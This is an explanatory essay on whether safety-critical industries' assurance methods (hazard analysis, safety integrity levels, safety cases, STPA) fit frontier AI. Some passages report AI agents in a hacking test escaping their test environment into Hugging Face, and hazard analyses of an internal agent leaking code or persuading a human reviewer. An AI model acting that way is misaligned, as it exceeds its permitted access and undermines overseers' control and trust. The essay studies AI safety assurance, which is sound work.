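# Safety engineers on whether other industries' proof-of-safety standards fit AI

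## How safety-critical industries show that a system is safe

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. Standard examples are nuclear reactors, airliners, railway signalling and chemical plants. Such a system generally cannot enter service until someone has shown, with evidence, that it is safe enough. Engineers use the term "assurance" for producing and checking that evidence. The "proof" they ask for is an argument backed by evidence rather than a mathematical proof, though it may include some mathematics.

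Engineers from these industries disagree with AI safety researchers, and with one another, about how far the practice can apply to general-purpose AI, meaning models that one company trains and many others put to uses the first company never listed. AI companies already use some of the same vocabulary in their frontier safety frameworks, the published rules by which they test their most capable models and choose safeguards. The terms have fairly exact meanings in the older industries, and much of the dispute depends on those meanings.

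### Safety, hazard and risk

To an engineer, safety means preventing a system from harming people, property or the natural environment. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines it this way and distinguishes it from whether the system does its job. A chemical plant can make exactly the product its owners wanted and still poison the river. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes safety as concerning the harm a system may do to its environment, and security as concerning the harm the environment may do to the system. The two overlap, since an intruder who switches off a safety device creates a safety problem.

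*Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems* (Brown, 2000) mentions a trip that closes a feed valve when the pressure in a vessel passes a set limit. Without the trip, the pressure could keep rising until the vessel burst. In this example, the excess pressure is the hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, and the burst is the hazardous event. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, so a rare explosion beside a canteen may carry more risk than a frequent leak in an empty yard.

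A risk threshold is the level above which someone must act and below which people may accept the risk, according to a definition that *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) takes from the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr. Starr suggested a ceiling for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) collects some figures in current use. For a worker in a large British industrial plant, the highest tolerable chance of death is one in a thousand a year, and the target is one in a million. A key aircraft component should fail less than once in a billion flight hours.

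Engineers can estimate a risk but cannot calculate how much of it a society should accept, which Bloomfield and Rushby treat as a social and political decision. Such decisions are not very consistent, since people seem to tolerate death by car more readily than death by plane or train.

Employers in Britain may have to reduce a risk even after it falls below the threshold. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 obliges them to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually call ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that the owner of a risk may stop only when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Engineers first try to eliminate the hazard, for instance by building the vessel strong enough to hold the full pressure of the feed. If they can't, they reduce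 the risk, and then someone must accept the remaining risk and sign for it.

### The eight steps

Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, summarize the traditional process in eight steps. They use an autopilot as their example, but the pressure vessel works just as well.

1. Environment. The engineers describe the world in which the system will operate: the feed and its pressure, the pipework, the ordinary control system that regulates the flow, the sensors and how often they fail, and the operators. The operators are trained people. Engineers do not design many critical systems for use by the untrained public.
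2. System requirements. These set out what the system must achieve in that world, and leave open how. The plant has to turn feed into product while holding the vessel near its working pressure.
3. Hazard analysis. The engineers look for circumstances that could lead to harm. A control valve might stick open, for example, and the pressure would then climb. Nuclear engineers also fix a "design basis", the worst events the plant has to withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami.
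4. Safety requirements. The feed must stop before the pressure reaches a stated limit, and this protection may fail only so often. There may be a demand for defence in depth too, such as a rule that no single fault can burst the vessel.
5. Requirements validation. The engineers ask whether the safety requirements deal with every hazard. A remedy often brings a hazard of its own: a valve that slams shut may send a surge back up the pipe. That goes back into the hazard analysis, and round they go until the list stops growing.
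6. System specification. Only now do they settle how the thing will work: a pressure transmitter, a small computer that compares the reading with the limit, and a valve that closes before the vessel can burst. If they notice a new hazard while writing this down, they send it back up to the earlier steps.
7. Implementation and verification. Builders make the trip, and verifiers check that the specification and the finished article satisfy the safety requirements. They can do this beforehand, by analysis and testing, or install a monitor that checks the system while it runs.
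8. Assurance case. Someone sets out the whole argument that the previous steps were enough, and a regulator or other decision-maker uses it to decide whether the plant may start up.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, although the methods are elementary: mostly code reviews, automated inspection of the program text, and testing. The work is slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to do it. Bloomfield and Rushby trace all modern aircraft failures to requirements validation, and often further back to a poor description of the environment, a missed hazard or a failing organisation. They cite the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the requirements had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor.

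They can hardly mean every crash, since pilots and weather cause some of them, and they give no count. But the claim is plausible for accidents in which an engineered system misbehaved. It comes from people with decades in the field, and the vessel shows how such an accident could happen. Suppose a runaway reaction inside the vessel raises the pressure, and nobody anticipated it. The trip closes the feed valve exactly as specified, and the vessel bursts anyway. Testing the trip against its specification would not have revealed the omission.

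### How reliable the protection must be

The safety requirements in Step 4 need a number for how often the trip may fail. For electrical, electronic and programmable equipment the usual source is the international standard IEC 61508, and Brown sets out the arithmetic. Say that without the trip the vessel would burst once in 10 years, and that the tolerable rate is once in 20,000 years. Then:

largest acceptable probability of failure on demand = tolerable frequency ÷ unprotected frequency = (1/20,000) ÷ (1/10) = 1/2,000 = 0.05%

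So the trip must cut the risk by a factor of 2,000. It can fail no more than once in every 2,000 times the pressure passes the limit.

The standard sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a protective function that has to act no more than about once a year, the bands are these:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
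| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

At 0.05%, the trip falls in SIL 3. That level applies to this function in this plant. If a mechanical relief valve already cut the frequency of bursts by a factor of ten, the trip would only have to cut it by a further factor of 200, and SIL 2 would be enough. This calculation assumes that the two devices fail independently, so it would be wrong if one blocked pipe could disable both.

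The standard also limits how low engineers can set the starting figure. They may not claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, unless they have built it to the standard as well. The example's rate of once in ten years is therefore close to the lowest they could claim for an ordinary control system.

With hardware, engineers can check whether a design meets its target because they have records of how often parts fail. A worked example in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) lists the parts of a pressure-protection system. Dangerous failures that the system does not itself detect come to about 2.1 per million hours for the valve assembly, 0.5 for the pressure transmitter and 0.02 for the electronics between them. Such a failure stays hidden until the next test, so on average it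 lasts half the interval between tests. A single chain of these parts, tested once a year, would be out of action roughly 1.1% of the time. That is SIL 1, and more than twenty times too unreliable for the vessel. The engineers would have to add a second valve or test much more often, and they would know from the failure rates to spend the money on the valve.

This kind of calculation does not work for software. Metal parts wear out and break at random, at measurable rates, but every software fault is a mistake of specification or design that was there from the start. In *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (2000), Redmill concluded that nobody can deduce a program's failure rate from component records, and that testing long enough to be confident of a very low rate would take impractically long. For software, the SIL therefore came to indicate how rigorous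 the development must be, with higher levels calling for more demanding methods of development and checking. Redmill acknowledged that the choice of methods rests on value judgements, and that following them neither guarantees that the software will meet its target nor proves that it has.

The older industries also lack measured failure rates for some of their critical software. They have a numerical target, a disciplined way of working towards it, and a long record of use.

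### The safety case

A safety case is a document that brings all this together in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Bloomfield and Rushby's "assurance case" extends the idea to properties other than safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), which guides Britain's nuclear inspectors, describes a trail from claims through arguments to evidence.

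For the vessel, the top claim might be that it will burst no more than once in 20,000 years. The argument splits this into smaller claims: dangerous pressure arises at most once in 10 years, the trip fails on at most one demand in 2,000, and nothing that causes the pressure also disables the trip. Evidence such as plant records, failure data and test results supports each claim. A reader who doubts the conclusion can identify which claim to dispute. The argument matters as much as the evidence, because test results alone do not show that engineers tested the right thing.

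Bloomfield and Rushby want a finished safety case to support a judgement of both how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. For example, an engineer might estimate a burst rate of once in 20,000 years with 95% confidence, which means expecting such estimates to be wrong one time in twenty.

The safety case must remain valid for as long as the plant exists. According to the nuclear regulator, it is mostly a statement of intent at the design stage and needs far more detail, evidence and analysis by the time the plant operates. It also sets the plant's operating limits and the maintenance and tests that staff must carry out. If the evidence for the trip assumes a test every six months and the operator tests it only every two years, the argument no longer holds, even though nobody has changed the equipment. The operator also needs a safety case for dismantling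 the plant before that work begins. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where the document serves only to approve a decision somebody has already made.

Safety cases entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965, the year of the *Nuclear Installations Act*. Site licence conditions require the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to review it periodically. Other industries mostly followed after disasters. *Regulatory reform*, a history by the consultancy Risktec, credits the chemical accidents at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976 with spreading the approach to major hazards in Britain and Europe. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended requiring safety cases offshore, and regulations did so in 1992. Britain's nuclear regulator notes that many other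 countries regulate differently.

The eight steps require somebody to know where the system will operate, what it is for and how it works inside. Bloomfield and Rushby see difficulties with all three for AI. Nobody has a strong understanding of how a trained model arrives at a particular output, which makes specification and verification (Steps 6 and 7) hard for anything built on machine learning. Khlaaf writes that a model's design determines how it learns, but not what it will learn. A general-purpose model also has no single environment. It may draft letters in one place and advise on drug doses in another, so its maker struggles to carry out Steps 1 to 5 at all. Bloomfield and Rushby would hand those steps to the companies that build the applications. An assurance case for the model alone would then have to rest on steps that its maker could not complete. Experts disagree about which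 of the eight steps anyone can carry out for a general-purpose AI model.

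## Heidy Khlaaf's case that AI companies have redefined safety

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer who audited nuclear plants and drones before working on AI. In 2022 she and four colleagues published *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, which sets out a method for listing and ranking the harms that could come from Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer programs. In 2023 she wrote a paper on AI risk assessment for the security firm Trail of Bits. She is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies. Over these years she has made largely the same argument, that AI companies took words from safety engineering and gave them new meanings, so that a product can appear to meet a standard it has never met.

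### Alignment and safety

AI researchers often use "safety" and "alignment" almost interchangeably. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and values people want it to. Khlaaf classes this as a system requirement, an engineering term for what a system must do to satisfy the people who want it. For the pressure vessel, "turn feed into product" is a system requirement. Engineers derive safety requirements by asking who could get hurt when the plant works as its owners intend, or when it fails to. A developer who treats alignment as the whole of safety has specified what the system should do without analyzing its hazards.

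In Khlaaf's view, adding "avoid harm" to a system's goals is not enough to make it safe, because a complex system can meet a well-meant specification and still cause unforeseen harm. Suppose a hospital's dosing model follows the doctors' wishes, but one clinic sends it patients' weights in pounds instead of kilograms. The doses would be more than double what they should be. The fault would lie in how the hospital connected the model to its other systems, not in the model's goals.

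The distinction seems sound so far, but Khlaaf also says that alignment should not count even as a part of safety, which is harder to accept. Her own definition of safety covers harm caused by a system's failure to do what its designers intended. Much alignment research is about one such failure, in which a model learns a different goal from the one its developers intended and acts on it. A hazard analyst could list that as a cause of harm, just as they would a stuck valve.

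Khlaaf and Myers West think the confusion has also done political harm. They quote a 2025 speech in which the US vice-president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and said the AI future would be won by building, starting with reliable power plants. Power plants are reliable in large part because of safety engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that a politician can set safety against reliability only once "safety" has lost its older meaning.

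### Methods for the wrong kind of fault

Khlaaf makes a similar complaint about methods in her 2023 paper. Some AI researchers had proposed borrowing failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of a machine might break and what would happen next. The method suits parts that break at random, at measured rates, but software goes wrong because of mistakes in its design. In Khlaaf's example, two threads of a program, running at the same time, wrongly use the same variable. Nothing has worn out, so a list of parts and their failure rates would not reveal the problem. The method suits large AI models even less, because their troublesome behaviour tends to emerge from the whole system. She recommends starting instead with a method that looks for hazards in the system as a whole, such as the US military's safety standard MIL-STD-882E.

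She rejects fault tree analysis for AI on the same grounds. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Two years later, though, Khlaaf and Myers West list both techniques among the well-established activities that AI companies should not replace with looser ones. These positions are compatible if the techniques apply to the equipment around a model but not to the model itself, though readers have to infer this.

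The looser activity they mean is "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to see whether its staff notice and how well they respond. In AI, it has come to mean prompting a model until it produces something harmful, then adjusting the model. Khlaaf would call this boundary testing or stress testing, a search for unusual inputs that make a system fail. She has similar doubts about proposals to pay outsiders for finding harms and to rank those harms with security scoring systems, which grade individual vulnerabilities, rather subjectively, and do not examine the design.

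Stress testing can find real faults even under the wrong name, but Khlaaf worries that customers or officials who read that a company has red-teamed its model will assume a rigour that was never there. A more practical objection is that testers who probe a model without a particular use in mind can collect many alarming outputs without being able to say which of them would hurt anyone.

### Assessing one use at a time

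As a remedy, Khlaaf proposes writing an operational design domain for every use of an AI system. The idea comes from self-driving cars, and it means a statement of the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather, for example, may be unsafe in a city or in snow. For AI, each statement would have five headings: the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as age and disability), and the assets at stake.

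For the hospital's dosing model, the application would be human health. The people would include the nurse who reads the dose, the patient who receives it and perhaps a pharmacist who checks it. Khlaaf wants the analyst to state the checker's role, because companies often mention a "human in the loop" without saying what the human should do. Her list of possible roles includes "warm body". The routes to harm would include the input data, where weights may be in pounds or kilograms, and the screen that displays the dose. Age and pregnancy matter because they change the safe dose. The analyst then looks for hazards under each heading and ranks them by multiplying probability by severity, using numbers where they exist and agreed categories otherwise.

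A company that wanted to use the same model in a law firm would have to repeat the assessment. Khlaaf thinks a general-purpose model cannot be assessed for everything at once, because it has too many uses, each with its own risks. She faults the 2022 Codex method because its sources of hazard, such as "application" and "system design", are too general to lead an analyst to particular hazards, and because it is unclear how anyone would apply it across many uses. The 2023 scheme keeps the Codex method's severity categories and adds the operational design domain to make the search for hazards systematic.

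This is much the same as Bloomfield and Rushby's proposal to leave the early steps to the companies that build applications. But Khlaaf's sample list has 17 areas of application, each containing many uses. An office assistant that staff consult about anything would need either a huge number of assessments or a restriction to the few uses somebody has assessed. Khlaaf would probably welcome the restriction. Assessing each application would still not cover damage a model does before anyone deploys it. To cover that, its maker would have to treat training and testing as uses too, with their own operational design domain.

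### Who decides how safe is safe enough

The calculation for the pressure vessel started from a tolerable rate of one burst in 20,000 years. Khlaaf and Myers West's 2025 paper is largely about who should choose such numbers for AI. They take their model from Chauncey Starr, the engineer who suggested the ceiling for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr helped develop the Hiroshima bomb on the Manhattan Project, thought President Truman was right to use it, and then spent years working on commercial nuclear power. In his scheme, engineers estimate how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and what would reduce it. Society decides how much of it to tolerate, based on how people see the risk as well as on its size.

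Starr described two ways of counting harm. On an individual scale, each further day of disability counts as worse than the one before, so disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. On a societal scale, which he associated with autocracies, severity is proportional to the total harm, so the two cases are equally bad. He thought that democracies mix the two scales, while autocracies and armies lean towards the societal one to protect the regime. He also considered it a mark of autocracy for technical experts to make the final decision instead of advising on it.

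No government has set a tolerable level of harm for AI, so in practice the companies choose it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that the companies have a financial interest in the answer, and accuse them of using a supposed arms race with China to justify loose limits. They also find it odd that people who compare AI to nuclear technology discard the thresholds that the nuclear age produced. Khlaaf took up that comparison herself in TIME in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023). Khlaaf and Myers West want legislators, judges and civil society to settle the thresholds together, and they admit that this could take years or decades.

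Safety engineers would mostly agree with the principle, but the history doesn't fully match it. Starr, a nuclear industry engineer, proposed a ceiling himself, and Khlaaf and Myers West say regulators and expert committees helped set American thresholds. Public agreement can also take decades, and a company that set no limit in the meantime would hardly be safer than one that set its own. The argument is stronger against treating a company's own limit as final than against letting the company set one.

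Khlaaf and Myers West then examine particular frameworks. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in the version they read, describes "safety cases with red-team validation" and defines them as a robustness target that the company sets on the basis of a safety case. This reverses the order used for the vessel, where engineers started with a tolerable burst rate, calculated the trip's target from it, and then used the safety case to argue that the trip met that target. If the target comes out of the safety case, the system has no independent standard to meet. They also object that the framework lists safety cases among its mitigations. Engineers use a safety case to work out whether a mitigation, such as a valve, reduces a risk enough.

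Khlaaf and Myers West criticize what Anthropic called an "affirmative case", an argument that its models will not try on their own to undermine the company's safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. They point out that the claim includes no number and does not define "autonomously", "undermine" or "catastrophe". An assessor can argue about whether a SIL 2 function meets its limit of failing on at most 1% of demands, but it is much harder to argue about whether a model meets a standard that nobody has stated.

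Both companies have since revised their documents. DeepMind's mistake looks like loose drafting and would be easy to correct. The missing number is more serious, because nobody has the failure rates needed to calculate one for a trained model. But the older industries set targets for their software without such rates, and an AI company could do the same and admit how weak its evidence is.

Some people in AI favour a simpler threshold, under which a system is safe enough if it does as well as the average human. Khlaaf and Myers West reject this because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. A tired clerk and a language model might misread the same number of forms, but the clerk's colleagues know what mistakes tired people make and where to look for them. Their objection seems right, but a hospital choosing between a model and an overworked pharmacist would still want to know which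 makes more errors.

Khlaaf and Myers West take their most persuasive examples from war, relying on press reports. The Israeli military used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza as part of choosing targets, although such models were known to do poorly in Arabic. Another algorithm estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile-phone data, but it didn't account for phones that were switched off or out of power, or for children who had no phone. An engineer who started by describing the environment would have had to include those children. The two also note that the US Navy's chief information officer advised against using commercial models in operations because of their security weaknesses.

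### The argument after 2026

Khlaaf and Myers West also wrote that deep neural networks, the technology behind current AI models, cannot solve tasks outside their training data. In 2026, AI models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which is strong evidence against this claim because the training data cannot have contained the answers. Someone could defend the claim by counting a problem as inside the training data whenever its methods appear there, but the claim would then be of little use in predicting what a model can do on a battlefield.

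The doubt about battlefields does not depend on that claim, however. A mathematician can let a model try a thousand times and keep the one proof that a checking program accepts. A protective device with that success rate would fail on 99.9% of demands, when even SIL 1 allows no more than 10%. Few jobs have a checker that good, and a soldier or nurse may have to act on the first answer. A system's best result shows its capability, but only evidence from a given use can establish its reliability, which is how often it achieves that result there. Khlaaf told Nature in September 2026, according to the AI Now Institute, that AI's "low reliability and accuracy rates in critical environments" concerned her much more than extinction. The mathematical results do not refute that concern, but error rates from 2025 do not prove it for the models of late 2026, so anyone deploying one would have to measure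 again.

The 2025 paper is less convincing on autonomous misbehaviour. Khlaaf and Myers West called the idea that models might inflict harm on their own speculative, and too hypothetical for a safety framework to handle. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, according to the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, and OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents were responsible. The break-in did no serious harm.

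In Bloomberg that September, Khlaaf replied that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the agents well before they reached Hugging Face's data. Anirudh Dinesh made a similar argument in Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, blaming a chain of poor human decisions rather than a rogue AI.

They may well be right about the security, but the reply concerns the safeguard, and the hazard remains. High pressure in a vessel is still a hazard when the vessel has an excellent automatic shutdown, and engineers install the shutdown because somebody recorded the hazard. Khlaaf and Myers West had given companies little reason to record this one. Khlaaf's earlier idea of an operational design domain fits the episode rather well, since the agents left the test environment, which was their domain.

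It is also uncertain how well ordinary security would work against more capable agents. The calculation for the pressure trip assumed that dangerous pressure arises no more than about once a year, and pressure does not adapt to get past the valve. A swarm of agents can test a barrier thousands of times in a few days and build on whatever works. The usual division between safety and security is little help here, because the system was itself the attacker.

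None of this shows that AI will kill everyone, a claim that people argued about loudly in public that September. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces the argument to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Khlaaf called talk of extinction "fear-mongering" and told CNN that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim.

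Safety engineers have trouble with that demand too, since nobody can watch a vessel for 20,000 years. They split the claim into smaller ones about valves and transmitters, which people can check. A percentage for extinction can't be checked this way when it is given alone, but some of the smaller claims behind it can be tested, such as how often agents escape from a test environment.

In a Nature article that month, Khlaaf argued that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as airlines and banks do. People can agree with this without sharing her view of extinction. Hubinger's estimate of 10% in ten years is roughly 1% a year, or 10,000 deaths a year per million people, while Starr's ceiling for nuclear power was 100. Anyone who believes Hubinger's figure has at least as much reason as Khlaaf to want someone other than the companies to set the limit. Anthropic's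 chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more outside observers the same month, but observers cannot impose the penalties Khlaaf wants.

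## Whether safety cases can be made to work for frontier AI

By early 2024, governments and academics were asking AI developers for evidence that their most capable models were safe, but had said little about what that evidence should look like. A proposed California law, for example, called for a "positive safety determination" that ruled out hazardous capabilities. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) tried to specify the evidence in more detail by borrowing a method that six British industries already used.

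In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues favoured safety cases partly for their flexibility. Detailed design rules for a fast-changing technology soon go out of date, whereas a developer who has to argue for an outcome can use whatever evidence suits the model. They also liked that reviewers treat a system as unsafe until its developer shows otherwise. Finally, a safety case would make a company defend its own frontier safety framework. If the framework sets a threshold for some dangerous ability, the company would have to explain why a model just below it is safe enough to release.

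Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, that the model behaves well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. They expected developers to move through these arguments in order as models grew more capable.

### Arguing from inability

An inability argument starts from a model's failure in a test and concludes that the model is safe. Clymer and colleagues list what has to be true for that to follow:

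1. Testers have worked out how users, or the model itself, could bring about a catastrophe if nothing restrained the model.
2. They have designed "proxy tasks", such that a model unable to do the tasks could not carry out those plans either.
3. The model fails the tasks, even after extra training in how to do them.
4. The extra training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. The model will go on failing for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or its developer modifies it.
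6. The testers are about as good at inventing dangerous plans as the people who might misuse the model.

The third item is a test result, but the others are judgements about testers, criminals and the future, and Clymer and colleagues admit that the last is hard to justify. No team of testers will think of every plan or find the best software to build around a model.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a possible safety case, meant to show that a model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The evidence consists of expert opinion on which abilities would be dangerous, test results, a report from outside testers and a forecast of how far users could improve the model after release. The case allows for a year of better prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Beyond those limits, the developer must write a new case.

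The figure of one in ten million is only an illustration, and nothing in that evidence could produce it. It is 500 times stricter than the tolerable rate for the pressure vessel, whose engineers had failure records for their valves. The AI safety case would be basing a very precise number on the judgment of a panel of experts.

Inability arguments have also started to fail. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Nobody can make an inability argument about cyberattacks for that model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at this level needs safeguards during development as well as before release, so its safety case has to rest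 on the safeguards or on the model's good behaviour. Clymer and colleagues thought in 2024 that showing good behaviour would probably require fundamental research advances.

### What the engineers object to

Bloomfield and Rushby found no proper hazard analysis and no defence in depth in the company and national frameworks of 2024. The frameworks relied on red teaming, and the usual remedy for a problem was to adjust the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding the henhouse. Engineers who cannot explain how a component works prefer to surround it with something they can explain, such as a "guard", a simple separate program that checks what the component does and blocks anything outside safe limits. The vessel's trip is such a guard, since it works from the pressure alone, without any information about the chemistry. Guards work best where a result is much easier to check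 than to produce, which is the case for a pressure reading but often not for legal advice.

The safety engineers also asked how the companies had chosen their hazards. The frameworks concentrated on worst cases, such as biological weapons, without explaining why they covered only those. But a minor harm may also become intolerable when a model repeats it for millions of people.

The complaint about hazard analysis still applied a year later. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) examined the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI and found that they included workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards.

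Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers wait until they are about to deploy a model to argue that it is safe, on the grounds that they have looked for problems and found none. The case for flying an aircraft rests mainly on years of careful design decisions, and only a small part of it is that the aircraft didn't crash in testing. For a model, the equivalent decisions would include what data to train on and whether to adopt a design whose reasoning is harder for people to read. They say the safety argument should then continue while the model is in use, until the developer retires it. Clymer and colleagues had said that they were concentrating on deployment, which they took to include use inside the company.

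The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports Feakins and colleagues on this. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test at the time, so a safety case written for the model's release would have come too late.

Their most specific example comes from a template that Arthur Goemans and colleagues published in 2024 for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Its claim C2.2 is that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". The template attaches evidence directly to this claim, without an argument connecting the two. Suppose the evidence is that the model failed forty hacking exercises, none of which was, by definition, a novel attack. To connect this evidence to the claim, the writer would have to argue that every novel attack needs at least one of the skills tested, and that the testers gave the model tools as good as an attacker's. A reader could then dispute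 either point, and the writer would probably also notice that forty failures cannot establish "no risk".

Clymer and colleagues' list supplies much of the missing argument, so the fault lies in this template more than in inability arguments generally.

Feakins and colleagues then sketch their own safety case for models that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its top claim is that the system does not lead to a catastrophe. The case then lists the events that could cause one and, for each event, the controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for every control. The developer first considers whether it can eliminate the hazard. It can't do so entirely, because the model learns from training data too vast to clean completely. It therefore reduces the risk by training the model on people's ratings of its answers. That method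 is imperfect, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Finally, a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including the tendency of models trained on ratings to flatter their users.

The sketch makes someone responsible for the remaining risk, which test reports alone do not do. Its engineering is rather weak, because both safeguards are adjustments to the model and so still depend on the system they are meant to control. Since they also act on the same network, a trick that gets past one may get past the other, much as one blocked pipe could disable both of the vessel's protective devices. Elsewhere in the paper, Feakins and colleagues mention restricting who may use a model, which would have been a more independent second barrier.

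They find extinction harder to handle, because even a tiny chance of it would seem to carry infinite severity. They turn to the ALARP principle, which lets a developer stop reducing a risk once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no effort is grossly disproportionate when the potential loss is infinite, so the developer could never stop. The principle is usable only if someone puts a finite value on the loss or sets a maximum acceptable probability for it.

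### Two attempts at a better case

Habli, one of Feakins's co-authors, had already proposed a broader structure with other engineers at the University of York in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). They noticed that two groups of researchers were writing safety cases for AI without much contact with each other. One group argued about narrow systems in known places, such as a program that spots pedestrians, and the other about the abilities of frontier models, apart from any particular use. The BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") joins the two approaches through linked sub-arguments about the ethical trade-offs, the whole system in which a model operates, models trained for one purpose, and general-purpose models.

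They explain the links with a program that recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors worry that it might recommend a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. This clinical hazard leads to a technical requirement to penalise such recommendations in training. Evidence about the training then supports the clinical claim, and a reviewer can trace the connection in either direction.

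The same approach clarifies what companies mean by a dangerous capability. Google DeepMind had described one as significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biological threats. Habli and colleagues point out that this description involves a hostile person with the necessary resources and access to the model, as well as the model's knowledge. A developer that separates these factors can see more places to intervene. The BIG argument can therefore include both the capability tests that frontier researchers run and the study of particular uses that Khlaaf wants. Habli and colleagues illustrate the argument with examples from several fields, but these can't show that it catches dangers a simpler safety case would miss.

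Mylius works on an earlier stage, the search for hazards. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control, which need not involve a broken part. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, draws a diagram of who or what controls what, and examines every command in it. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, wrong for the circumstances, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or not long enough. Finally, the analyst works out how each of these could happen.

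For the vessel, the command is "close the feed valve". The command might never come, come when a sudden closure would send a surge up the pipe, come after the vessel has burst, or end too early and let the feed back in. Even a trip that is working perfectly could cause any of these failures if somebody had set its limits wrongly.

Mylius tried the method on a safety case sketch by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, about an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might leak its code. The trial covered one of 18 hazards and closely examined four unsafe commands. Mylius found technical causes, including an ordinary software bug, and human ones. Security staff might lack the authority to order a shutdown when research managers resisted, and the agent might persuade a human reviewer to approve something harmful.

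These findings are useful, but Korbak and colleagues did not mean their sketch to be exhaustive, and Mylius did not compare STPA with another method or with brainstorming. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. A pilot at Google provides better evidence of how much work STPA takes. Two engineers there spent five months part-time applying it to the reliability of a service, and found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. STPA doesn't estimate how likely an accident is, though, so a safety case with a numerical target would need that estimate from another source.

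### Doubts about safety cases themselves

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who co-wrote the STPA handbook, is a prominent critic of safety cases. She argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Habli and colleagues concede that nobody has robust evidence that safety cases work, and that industries adopted them largely because they seemed sensible. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but confirmation bias would lead practitioners to that opinion even if safety cases were ineffective.

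The standard warning about safety cases is the loss of a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but in the Nimrod Review of 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had treated the work as paperwork and assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about thirty years. An AI company that has released a dozen models without a catastrophe could easily make the same assumption.

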